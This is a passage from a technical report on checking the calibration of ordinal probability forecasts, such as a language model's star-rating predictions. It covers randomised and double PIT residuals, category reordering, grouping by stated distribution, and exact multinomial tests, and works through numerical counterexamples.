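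The equivalence requires knowing the density exactly. A histogram with ten bars can miss errors that nearly cancel everywhere except in a narrow interval. If half the questions have a stated probability of 0.30 and a true probability of 0.40, and the other half have a stated probability of 0.31 and a true probability of 0.21, the density is 0.77 between 0.30 and 0.31 and within 0.01 of 1 everywhere else. The bar from 0.3 to 0.4 would then be 0.98 high.

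### Three or more categories

With three categories, a stated distribution has two cut points, and its errors produce a step in the density of the residuals at each. Two different stated distributions can share a cut point, so a step up from one can cancel a step down from the other. Uniform residuals therefore don't prove that the stated distributions are right.

Resin and colleagues give an example in which all the steps cancel. A model states three distributions equally often, labelled here by where they put most of their probability.

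| | Stated probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Middle | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/12, 1/6, 5/12 |
| High | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |

All three are badly wrong. The highest category never occurs when the model gives it a 25% chance in the "low" distribution, and the middle category occurs a sixth of the time when the model gives it a 50% chance.

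All the cut points lie at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, so the density is constant within each quarter of the interval. Dividing the true probabilities by the stated ones gives the following densities.

| | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Middle | 5/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| High | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled residuals are exactly uniform, however many questions the evaluator collects. The residuals from the "low" and "high" distributions together form a hump, and those from the "middle" distribution form a U that cancels it out.

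The average stated probabilities do not even match the overall frequencies of the categories. The lowest category occurs with probability (2/3 + 5/12 + 0)/3 = 13/36, but its average stated probability is 12/36. The highest category also occurs with probability 13/36, and the middle one with probability 10/36. Probabilistic calibration therefore does not imply marginal calibration.

Corrections based on pooled residuals also fail when errors cancel exactly, because a method that adjusts forecasts until their pooled residuals are uniform has nothing to correct. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs such an example with two equally common types of forecast. Both types give the right probability of exceeding a fixed threshold but the wrong probabilities for how far above it outcomes lie. The threshold sits at 0.80 on the residual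 scale for one type and at 0.90 for the other, so pooled residuals between these values mix outcomes above the threshold with outcomes below it. On an ordinal scale, the boundary between four and five stars likewise lies at a different residual value for each stated distribution, so a bar in the pooled histogram does not correspond to any one category.

### Reordering the categories

The cancellation in Resin and colleagues' example depends on how the stretches line up, and reordering the categories moves them. Placing category 3 before category 2 for every question gives these densities.

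| Order 1, 3, 2 | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Middle | 5/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Average | 1 | 13/9 | 5/9 | 1 |

The second quarter of the interval now has 44% too many residuals and the third has 44% too few. Auto-calibrated forecasts have uniform residuals in every order, so the stated distributions must be wrong. This non-uniformity is also much easier to detect than the error in the category frequencies. The excess in the second quarter reaches two standard errors after about 60 questions, whereas the difference between 13/36 and 12/36 takes about 1,100.

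Reordering can also reveal errors that don't show in the category frequencies. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) gives an example with the same three stated distributions but different true ones: (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). In the natural order the residuals are uniform, and each category occurs a third of the time, which matches its average stated probability. Swapping categories 2 and 3 changes the four densities to 1, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8.

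Reversing the whole scale gives no new check, because it only mirrors the histogram. Three categories therefore allow three different checks, and five allow 60. Resin and colleagues suggest trying several orders, possibly chosen at random. The evaluator should judge each order separately, because pooling the residuals across orders can make the deviations cancel again. In their example, the order 2, 1, 3 gives densities of 1, 5/9, 13/9 and 1, which exactly offset those for the order 1, 3, 2.

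For ordinal answers, these extra checks can show that something is wrong but do little to identify it. A U shape or a slope in the residual histogram can be read as "too narrow" or "one star too high" only when the answers are in their natural order, not in an order such as one, four, two, five, three stars.

A forecast can have uniform residuals in every order of the answers and still be miscalibrated. Resin and colleagues describe a forecast over three categories whose residuals are uniform in all six orders and whose category frequencies are correct. But when it gives its top answer a probability of 2/3, that answer is right 4/5 of the time. An ordinary check of top-answer confidence would catch this error.

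Counting unknowns and equations also shows that a model can have uniform residuals in every category order even when some of its stated distributions are wrong. Suppose a model states every distribution over three categories whose probabilities are positive multiples of 1/9, each equally often. There are 28 of these distributions. For each one, the true probabilities of the three categories must sum to 1, so two of them are free, which gives 56 unknowns in total. Requiring uniform residuals in all six orders and correct category frequencies imposes at most 51 linear equations. One solution is that every stated distribution is right. Because there are more unknowns than equations, there are also infinitely many solutions close to that one in which some stated distributions are wrong.

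### Relations to other kinds of calibration

Resin and colleagues order notions of calibration by which ones imply others. Auto-calibration is at the top and implies all the rest. Conditional exceedance probability calibration is just above probabilistic calibration and applies to groups of questions with the same stated quantile. For example, among questions whose stated median is four stars, half the residuals must be at or below 0.5, and the equivalent must hold for every other level and category. Averaging over these groups gives uniform residuals in the whole pool.

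Probabilistic calibration in turn implies that the model's stated quantiles are right on average. For any level α, at most a share α of outcomes fall below the stated α-quantile, and at least a share α fall at or below it. An interval from each question's 10% quantile to its 90% quantile therefore contains at least 80% of the outcomes. This guarantee applies to the pool of questions, not to any particular kind of question. The intervals also tend to be wider than their nominal level requires, because they must include whole categories. With stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the 80% interval covers categories 1 to 4, which have a total probability of 90%. Pion and Vazquez show that randomising at the ends of the interval gives exactly the nominal probability.

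Marginal calibration is on a separate branch, where threshold calibration implies it. Threshold calibration requires that when the model gives a 25% chance of, say, three stars or fewer, this happens 25% of the time, and that the same holds for every other probability and cut point. Each cut point turns the ordinal answer into a yes-or-no question, so by the result for two categories, threshold calibration is equivalent to uniform residuals for each of these questions separately.

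A forecast that is right at every cut point can still have non-uniform residuals on the full scale. The table compares three sets of true probabilities, each for the stated distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), in that order.

| True probabilities | Residuals uniform? | Category frequencies right? | Right at every cut point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3, 0), (5/12, 1/6, 5/12), (0, 1/3, 2/3) | Yes | No | No |
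| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, also from Resin and colleagues, the model states (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for three fifths of the questions and each of the other distributions for one fifth. The densities of the residuals are 1, 0.76, 1.24 and 1. So neither branch implies the other, and both the residuals and the category frequencies are worth checking. The model in the middle row passes all three checks, although none of its stated distributions is right.

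Resin and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that residuals that are uniform under every ordering of the categories imply marginal calibration, and that conditional exceedance probability calibration implies threshold calibration. Double PIT calibration, a property of the simple PIT, neither implies probabilistic calibration nor follows from it.

### A model that knows only the base rates

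The model described earlier, which gives every review the pool's average distribution, has all these properties, although it uses no information about individual reviews. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a weather forecaster who always stated the long-run distribution had as flat a histogram as one who used all the available information. They concluded that a good forecast should be as sharp (concentrated) as possible while still being calibrated.

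A calibration check therefore needs a companion that rewards information. The usual choice is a proper score, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The ranked probability score is a proper score for ordinal answers. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which uses it for confidence labels from "low" to "very high", defines it for K categories as

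RPS = Σ [F(k) − 1(Y ≤ k)]², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1,

where 1(Y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome is category k or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose the stated probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, and category 4 occurs. The values of F at the four cut points are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, and the indicator is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.60. A model that puts all its probability on one category gets a score equal to the number of categories by which it misses. The score thus respects the order of the answers, though it gives every cut point equal weight.

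Gneiting and Resin write an average score as miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score that the base rates would get. Discrimination is the improvement possible because the model distinguishes between questions, and miscalibration is how much the score worsens because the model gives those questions the wrong probabilities. The parts for the pool of 200 reviews with distributions A and B are as follows.

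| Forecast | Residuals uniform? | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each for the right group | Yes | 0 | 0.226 | 0.806 | 0.580 |
| Overall distribution for every review | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| A and B, each for the wrong group | No | 0.905 | 0.226 | 0.806 | 1.485 |

The score can separate the top two rows, which the residuals cannot, but it does not show why a forecast does badly. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* describes lower scores as better ordinal calibration. This is too simple, because a model that distinguishes the two groups of reviews could have a miscalibration of 0.1 and still score 0.680, much better than the 0.806 of the perfectly calibrated base rates.

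## When no continuous covariate exists

Some residuals for ordinal outcomes require a continuous covariate, which is a recorded numerical feature of each case, such as a patient's age, that varies over a continuum and on which the predictions depend. Questions for a language model often lack one. When a model predicts review ratings, for example, the evaluator may have only the review's text, the model's probabilities and the reviewer's rating. The randomised PIT residual is still valid in that situation. The requirement for a continuous covariate comes from methods that try to avoid randomisation, and it is stricter than even those methods need.

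### The double PIT

Yang (2024), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, objects that randomised residuals add "an artificial layer of noise" to the data, and constructs a residual without it. The construction starts from the simple PIT, F(Y), which is not uniform on an ordinal scale even if the probabilities are right. However, the stated distributions imply a distribution for F(Y). Let H(s) be the probability that F(Y) is at most s if every stated distribution in the pool is right. The double PIT is H(F(Y)).

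Any continuous variable becomes uniform when transformed by its own cumulative distribution function. The double PIT applies this transformation to F(Y), so it is uniform under a correct model if F(Y) is continuous. A continuous covariate can make F(Y) continuous even though Y has only a few possible values. In a regression on age, for example, the stated probability of the lowest category might be 0.187 for one patient and 0.188 for a slightly older one.

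Yang calculates the residual for question i in three steps.

1. Compute the simple PIT, a = F(Y), for question i.
2. For every other question j, find the largest value of its cumulative distribution function that does not exceed a. If all its values exceed a, use 0.
3. Average the numbers from step 2.

The average estimates H(a) because, if the probabilities for question j are right, the number from step 2 is the chance that question j's simple PIT is at most a. Yang leaves question i out of the average because including it would bias the estimate.

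The earlier pool has 200 reviews, half with distribution A and half with distribution B. The cumulative probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.70 and 1 for A, and 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1 for B. A review with distribution A and a three-star rating has a = 0.25. Each of the 99 other A reviews contributes 0.25, and each of the 100 B reviews contributes 0 because B's lowest cumulative probability is above 0.25. The residual is 99 × 0.25/199, or 0.124.

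All the other A reviews with three stars get the same residual. The pool produces only eight different values, and if the probabilities are right, 37.5% of the residuals equal 0.70. With two stated distributions, the second transform cannot make the residuals uniform.

### Outcomes in the top category

Ordinal scales have a further problem that unbounded counts do not. When the outcome is the top category, F(Y) equals 1 whatever the stated distribution, so these outcomes form a lump at 1 that no covariate can spread out.

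Yang keeps the original residual for lower outcomes and uses a different one for the top category. In effect, the new residual ranks the questions with a top-category outcome by the stated probability of the *lowest* category. Suppose review i received five stars. Its residual is the average of contributions from all the other reviews. Each contributes 1 if its stated probability of one star is no higher than review i's, and otherwise contributes its stated probability of four stars or fewer. The residual lies between γ and 1, where γ is the average stated probability of an outcome below the top category. If the model is correct, the residuals for five-star reviews fill this range evenly, and the others fill the range from 0 to γ.

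This restores uniformity but discards information. Suppose the model gave two reviews the same 2% chance of one star, but gave the first a 90% chance of five stars and the second a 10% chance. If both receive five stars, their residuals after this repair are nearly identical, although the second outcome was far more surprising. The randomised residual would lie between 0.10 and 1 for the first review and between 0.90 and 1 for the second.

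The repair also needs its own quantity that varies continuously. If a model gave every review a 1% chance of one star, the five-star reviews would again share a single value.

### A curve built from cut points

An earlier method, from *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes* (Yang, 2019), also relies on a continuous covariate but produces a curve instead of a residual for each question. It builds on the fact that, if a stated distribution is right, the simple PIT, F(Y), is at most s with probability s exactly when s is one of the distribution's cumulative probabilities. For example, if a model correctly states probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, F(Y) is at most 0.70 in 70% of cases, as it should be, but at most 0.50 in only 30%.

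For each value of s, the method therefore takes the questions with a cut point close to s, gives the closest ones the most weight, and computes the weighted share of outcomes that fell at or below the cut point. If the model is correct, this share is close to s, so plotting it against s gives a roughly diagonal line. With only two categories, the curve is a smoothed version of the familiar plot of an event's frequency against its predicted probability.

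A continuous covariate varies the cut points across questions, so a large sample will include a question with a cut point near any given s. Yang's proof that the curve approaches the diagonal requires at least one continuous covariate with a nonzero effect on the predictions. The proof also shows that the curve converges more slowly than an ordinary average, and so needs a larger sample, because its value at s uses only questions with cut points near s. Yang chooses the neighbourhood width that brings the curve closest to the diagonal, which makes the check somewhat lenient.

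If a language model stated only probabilities that were multiples of 5%, there would be no cut points between 0.65 and 0.70, so the curve would have a gap there. At 0.65 and 0.70 themselves, the evaluator could calculate the share from the questions with exactly that cut point, without smoothing.

### Why a random draw can replace the covariate

A uniform variable takes any particular value with probability zero, so a residual with finitely many possible values can never be exactly uniform. If a model uses 50 different distributions over five categories, there are 250 combinations of a stated distribution and an outcome. Any formula that uses only the stated distribution and the outcome can therefore produce at most 250 different residuals, however many transforms it contains.

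A continuous covariate removes the limit by making the number of possible stated distributions infinite. But the argument only requires something in the formula to vary continuously, and in the randomised residual, the draw U does.

*New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) notes that adding continuous noise to the outcome and then applying the ordinary PIT gives the randomised residual. A rating of four stars, for example, becomes a random point between 3 and 4. Together, the stated probabilities and the noise distribution give this new variable a continuous distribution, so the proof for continuous outcomes applies without change. The noise can have any continuous distribution over an interval of length 1, provided that the transform takes that distribution into account.

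In the usual formula for Z, the draw U must be uniform. *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public CONUS+ Reactor Spectra* (2026), a physics paper that applies the residual to event counts, explains that a different distribution for U would generally make the density uneven within each stretch. It also notes that the counts remain discrete and only the transformed variable becomes continuous.

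The difference between the two residuals is clearest when the model gives every question the same distribution, so that no covariate affects the predictions. With stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the predicted chance that F(Y) is at most 0.70 is 0.70. The second transform therefore maps 0.70 to itself, and it does the same for the other four values. Without the adjustment for the top category, the double PIT equals the simple PIT, which is not uniform. The randomised residual is exactly uniform, because the proof for one stated distribution does not involve a covariate. The random draw does not hide wrong probabilities, because the number of residuals in each category's interval still depends on how often that category occurs.

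### Continuity without a recorded covariate

Even for the double PIT, a covariate matters only because it makes the predicted probabilities vary. Yang and Lee (2026), in *Assessment Tools for Regression Models with Discrete and Semicontinuous Outcomes*, describe the software package that implements the method. Its function for ordinal outcomes takes only the outcomes, the order of the categories and a table of predicted probabilities.

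Resin and colleagues state the condition in terms of F(Y) itself. Let k be the top category and γ the average stated probability of an outcome below it. They assume that every stated distribution gives the top category some probability and that, among outcomes below the top, F(Y) varies continuously. Under these assumptions, F(Y) follows its predicted distribution exactly when two things hold:

- The share of outcomes below the top category equals γ.
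- Among those outcomes, H(F(Y)) is uniform between 0 and γ.

A continuous covariate is not always enough to meet the assumption. If the model varies its other probabilities with the patient's age but always gives the lowest category 5%, all outcomes in that category have F(Y) = 0.05. With a language model, F(Y) can be continuous for all practical purposes even if the evaluator has recorded no numerical feature of the reviews. The model's token probabilities have many decimal places and depend on the whole text of the question, so without rounding, two different reviews will rarely produce the same values.

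Verbalised probabilities in round numbers do not meet the condition. If they are all multiples of 5%, F(Y) has at most 20 possible values above zero. If the distribution comes from five sampled answers, F(Y) has only five such values, and the assumption about the top category also fails whenever none of the answers falls in it. The randomised residual has the same guarantee for all of these distributions.

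In a finite sample, the double PIT may still work reasonably well if F(Y) takes enough different values. Yang applied it to 900 counts of soldering faults on circuit boards, where all five features were categorical. Their levels allow up to 900 combinations, so the predictions varied widely without a continuous covariate. The residuals showed a clear S-shaped departure for a Poisson model, while a negative binomial model, which allows more variation in the counts, fitted much better. Averaging 20 verbalised distributions could similarly help when checking a language model's probabilities, since averaging 20 multiples of 5% gives multiples of 0.25%.

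The check on the share of outcomes below the top category is essential. Resin and colleagues give an example with two categories in which the model's probability for the lower one, W, is uniform between 0 and 0.5, but the true probability is 2W. The lower category therefore occurs half the time, twice as often as predicted. Among those outcomes, H(F(Y)) equals W² and is uniform between 0 and 0.25, as it would be if the model's probabilities were correct, so a histogram of these values alone would not reveal the error. The randomised residual would have a density of 1 everywhere under correct probabilities, but here its density approaches 2 near 0 and is 0.61 above 0.5.

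### Comparing predicted and actual distributions of F(Y)

The idea behind the double PIT does not require a uniform residual at all. Resin and colleagues define double PIT calibration as the property that F(Y) has the distribution that the forecasts imply. If K(s) is the actual probability that F(Y) is at most s, the definition is

H(s) = K(s) for every s between 0 and 1.

This makes sense for any set of stated distributions, even one with only round numbers. To estimate H(s), the evaluator finds each question's largest cumulative probability that does not exceed s and averages these values over the pool. K(s) is estimated by how often F(Y) is at most s. Neither calculation needs a covariate or a random draw.

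Auto-calibration implies double PIT calibration, and the two are equivalent when there are only two categories. With three or more categories, neither double PIT calibration nor uniformity of the randomised residual implies the other. Resin and colleagues prove this with one counterexample in each direction.

In the first example, a model outputs each of six distributions over three categories equally often. The last two columns of the table give each distribution's contribution to H and K at s = 0.4.

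| Stated probabilities | True probabilities | H(0.4) | K(0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.267 | 0.250 |

The distribution in the second row has cumulative probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The largest that does not exceed 0.4 is the first, for the lowest category, which has a stated probability of 0.4 but occurs 60% of the time. The first row contributes nothing because its smallest cumulative probability, 0.6, exceeds 0.4.

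All six stated distributions are wrong, but the randomised residuals are exactly uniform. In the lowest fifth of the interval, the six densities are 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which average 1. The densities also average 1 in each of the other four fifths. The residuals stay uniform under every reordering of the categories. The category frequencies are right, the forecast is right at every cut point, and the usual check of the top answer's confidence reveals no error. But double PIT calibration fails, because H(0.4) is 0.267 and K(0.4) is 0.250.

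The fifth distribution explains the disagreement. Its middle category has a stated probability of 0.4 but occurs 60% of the time. The randomised residual spreads these outcomes over the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, so half of the excess falls below 0.4 and offsets a shortage of other outcomes there. The simple PIT records them all at 0.6, so the shortage below 0.4 remains visible.

An evaluator who compared H and K only at 0.4 would need about 5,500 answers for an 80% chance of detecting this small gap with a standard test at the 5% level. Comparing the counts at all five possible values of F(Y) reduces the number needed to about 1,400, mainly because F(Y) equals 0.6 in 23.3% of cases instead of the predicted 20%.

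The second example goes the other way. A model again states three distributions equally often.

| Stated probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 |

H and K agree everywhere, and both equal 1/6 at 0.25, 5/12 at 0.5 and 2/3 at 0.75. The first and third distributions each give a probability of one half that F(Y) is at or below 0.5. F(Y) is never that low for the first distribution and always is for the third, so the two errors cancel.

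The problem is visible in the randomised residuals, whose density is 2/3, 4/3, 2/3 and 4/3 over the four quarters of the interval. About 100 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting this. The category frequencies also fail to match the stated probabilities, since the lowest category occurs one sixth of the time but has an average stated probability of one third.

Adding continuous variation does not make the two checks equivalent. Resin and colleagues suggest adding a fourth category at the top of the order. Its stated probability varies continuously and is always correct, and the probabilities of the other three categories shrink in proportion. They expect both examples to keep their properties. The choice between the checks therefore depends on more than whether a continuous covariate exists, and an evaluator can use both, as Resin and colleagues propose for ordinal outcomes.

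### What a covariate adds

Randomised residuals remain valid without a continuous covariate, meaning that correct probabilities still produce the expected pattern. However, the evaluator has less power to detect wrong probabilities, because there is no covariate by which to sort the questions and look for errors that cancel when all the questions are pooled.

Yang gives an example with 3,154 healthy men, 255 of whom developed heart disease during the study. Yang deliberately omitted age from a model of the disease. The randomised residuals looked satisfactory, and a standard goodness-of-fit test showed no problem (p = 0.62). But when Yang sorted the men by age, the running total of actual cases diverged clearly from the running total the model predicted.

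The result from the randomised residuals may still have been correct. A model without age can give probabilities that are right on average among men with the same prediction, yet too high for the younger men and too low for the older ones. Its residuals should then be uniform when all the men are pooled. Someone without the men's ages could still run a valid calibration check, but could not find this error. The running-total method also has a drawback for ordinal answers with more than two categories. It adds up the category numbers, so its result depends on the distances between them.

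When a covariate does exist, plots of randomised residuals against it are easier to interpret than plots of double PIT residuals. If the stated distributions are right given the covariate, the randomised residuals are uniform at every value of it, so any trend is a sign of error. Double PIT residuals are uniform only when all observations are pooled. With two categories, for example, all outcomes in the lower category with a stated probability p have nearly the same residual, H(p), so they trace out a curve even when the model is right. Yang acknowledges that this makes plots of double PIT residuals against predictors uninformative.

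An evaluator with no recorded features can still group the questions by their stated distributions. In the example with six distributions, comparing the outcomes with the stated probabilities separately for each distribution would need only about 120 answers for an 80% chance of detecting miscalibration. This comparison is easiest when the model often repeats its distributions, which is also when the double PIT lacks the continuity it needs.

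## Residuals within groups of similar stated distributions

Under auto-calibration, the randomised PIT residual Z is independent of the stated distribution F. The residuals must then be uniform in the whole pool and in any group of questions selected using only F. When a covariate is missing, an evaluator can therefore group the questions by F instead to separate errors that cancel in the pool.

In the example with three equally common stated distributions ("low", "middle" and "high"), all three are wrong, but the pooled residuals are exactly uniform. Within the three groups, the residuals' densities over the four quarters of the interval are (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 0), (5/3, 1/3, 1/3, 5/3) and (0, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3), respectively. With 30 answers in the "low" group, no residuals fall in the top quarter, which would happen about once in 5,600 such samples if the stated probabilities were right. The "high"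 group has the same gap in the bottom quarter. In the "middle" group, about 5 of 30 residuals fall between 1/4 and 3/4, instead of the expected 15. Splitting 90 answers into these groups is therefore enough to reveal errors that the pooled residuals would never show.

### Choosing the groups

We can group answers by any feature of F but not by the outcome, because grouping by outcome can make the residuals non-uniform even if the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, every review that received five stars has a residual in the top stretch.

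Grouping by identical F is the most thorough choice, and reveals miscalibration even in the three-category forecast that passed the checks on pooled residuals, category frequencies and cut points. The residual densities for that forecast's "low" distribution are 1, 1, 0.4 and 1.6. But identical distributions may be rare, so an evaluator usually has to group by a coarser feature, and each feature is suited to detecting a different kind of error.

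Grouping by the most likely category or by the mean category separates optimistic forecasts from pessimistic ones. In the earlier example of a model that drifts towards the middle of the scale, the pooled density stayed between 0.80 and 1.15. Grouping by the most likely category puts the bad reviews in one group and the good ones in another. Among the bad reviews, 60% of the residuals fall below 0.4 instead of 40%, a gap of four standard errors with 100 reviews. Grouping by spread would not help, because the two stated distributions are mirror images and therefore equally wide.

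Grouping by spread is the better choice if a model's narrow stated distributions are too narrow and its wide ones are too wide. Suppose half the questions have stated probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 when all five categories are equally likely, and the other half have the stated and true distributions swapped. The pooled density of the residuals stays between 0.75 and 1.25. Both stated distributions have a mean of 3, so grouping by the mean leaves them together. Grouping by spread separates them and shows a U shape in one group and a hump in the other, with densities from 0.5 to 2. The five-parameter correction for ordinal ratings in *CORDIAL* includes both an offset and a concentration, so it is sensible to check location and spread separately.

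The mean and variance depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. The choice of numbers affects which questions are grouped together, but not whether their residuals are uniform under auto-calibration. An evaluator who wants to use only the order of the categories can group by the median category.

Gneiting and Resin point out that among questions with the same stated variance, the outcomes of an auto-calibrated forecast can have a different variance. For example, the star-rating distribution from the start of the report and its mirror image both have a variance of 1.09. If they are equally common and both correct, the outcomes of the combined group have a variance of 1.90, because the two means differ. Comparing that with the stated variance would make the model look overconfident, even though its residuals would be uniform.

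A safer check compares each category's frequency in the group with its average stated probability there. Resin and colleagues call agreement between the two "distribution calibration" with respect to the grouping feature. Auto-calibration implies this agreement for every feature of F.

### Topics and other recorded categories

A recorded category, such as a product type or a question's topic, can also define groups. Weather forecasters similarly split rank histograms, which count how often the observation falls in each position among a set of simulated forecasts. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) uses separate histograms for land above and below 200 metres, because one histogram for the whole region can hide opposite errors. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) describes split histograms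 as giving a more detailed picture of reliability.

Auto-calibration and uniform residuals within every topic do not imply each other. Residuals can be uniform within every topic without auto-calibration, because errors can cancel inside a topic. A model can also be auto-calibrated and have non-uniform residuals within topics. Suppose a model gives the five ordered answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for every review. The true probabilities are 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 for software reviews and the same values in reverse order for music reviews, and the two types are equally common. The model is auto-calibrated, so no grouping by F can reveal a problem. But the density of the residuals falls from 1.5 to 0.5 within software and rises from 0.5 to 1.5 within music, because the model missed information in the product type.

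In machine learning, calibration within many groups at once is called multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no properties of a model's responses, such as whether they contain a hallucination. Its topic groups can overlap, so a question about a medical regulation may count as both medicine and law. Where no topic labels exist, the paper suggests forming groups from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

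### Finer groups and fewer answers

Errors are less likely to cancel within finer groups, but each group contains fewer answers. If an evaluator divides 300 answers into three groups of 100, the share of residuals in any quarter of the interval has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 30 groups of 10, it is about 14 points. A density of 4/3 in one quarter raises its share from 25% to 33%, an increase of almost two standard errors in the larger groups and well under one in the smaller.

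In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) study the same problem for tests that compare outcomes directly with stated probabilities. They show that the best number of groups depends on how abruptly the errors change with the stated probabilities. If the change can be arbitrarily abrupt, no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite dataset. Their test tries several groupings, from coarse to fine, and rejects calibration if any of them shows a large enough error after correcting for the number tried. It tests auto-calibration itself but does not use the order of the categories.

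Testing residuals in several groups requires the same allowance. With 20 separate groups and a 5% test in each, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving each test a threshold of 0.25%. The correction remains valid if the groups overlap.

No such correction works if the evaluator draws group boundaries around the worst residuals after seeing them, because the number of groupings that could have been tried is unknown. The evaluator should fix the groups before seeing the outcomes, including a rule for ties if the groups are defined by the most likely category. Another option is to search for suspicious groups in one half of the answers and test them in the other half.

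### Counting categories directly

When a model uses only a few distinct distributions, the evaluator doesn't need residuals within the groups. Suppose n questions share the same F, and category k occurs n(k) times. The residual adds only a random position within the stretch for the outcome, and that position is uniform whether or not the probabilities are right. All the evidence about calibration is therefore in the counts. Pearson's statistic compares them with their expected values:

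X² = Σ [n(k) − n f(k)]² / [n f(k)], summed over the categories.

In the "low" group, 30 answers might split 20, 10 and 0 across the three categories, where the stated probabilities imply 15, 7.5 and 7.5. X² is then 10, and the usual chi-square approximation with two degrees of freedom gives a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the stated probabilities are right) of 0.007. Any 30 answers with none in the top category give an X² of at least 10, so this group always fails the test, even after a Bonferroni correction for three groups. The "middle" group fails about 90% of the time.

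Adding the three values of X² gives a single test with six degrees of freedom, which needs no correction for multiple tests. By the chi-square approximation, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the errors with about 40 answers in total. Adding X² values avoids the cancellation that affects pooled residuals, because X² cannot be negative.

The chi-square approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. In *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Resin (2023) instead computes exact p-values by adding up the probabilities of all sets of counts at least as extreme as the observed one. In one simulated case with 100 answers and a category with a stated probability of 0.2%, the exact p-value for X² was 0.019 and the approximate one was 0.007. The exact p-value also depends on the statistic. For another set of counts, it was 0.14 with Pearson's statistic and 0.036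 with the likelihood-ratio statistic, so an evaluator should choose the statistic before seeing the results.

The exact calculation is fast when there are few categories. The algorithm, which also appears in *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (2020), took 0.59 milliseconds per case on average with five categories and 100 answers.

Resin applies the test to 21,240 football forecasts, each giving probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Few forecasts are identical, so Resin groups similar ones using a hexagonal grid over the triangle of possible forecasts. The calibration simplex plots each group as a dot. The dot's shift shows the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequencies, and its colour shows the p-value. A few groups had a p-value of exactly zero, which is possible only if an outcome with a stated probability of zero occurred. The cause appears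 to have been faulty data, as some matches that ended in a penalty shoot-out were recorded as draws.

If the forecasts in a group differ, the counts no longer follow the distribution that the test assumes. Resin tests the counts as if every forecast in the group equalled the average, and simulations confirmed that this made no visible difference to the football results. The effect can be large when the forecasts differ more. If half the questions have a 10% chance of "yes" and half have 90%, the number of "yes" answers varies much less than if every question had a 50% chance, so the test would be too lenient. Simulating outcomes from each question's own distribution avoids this problem, as does returning to randomised residuals, which are uniform under auto-calibration however much the distributions differ.

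### Threshold calibration and its diagrams

Threshold calibration uses a different grouping for each cut point on the scale. For the cut between three and four stars, it groups the questions by F(3), the stated probability of three stars or fewer. In symbols, the requirement is

Q(Y ≤ t | F(t)) = F(t) for every category t below the top.

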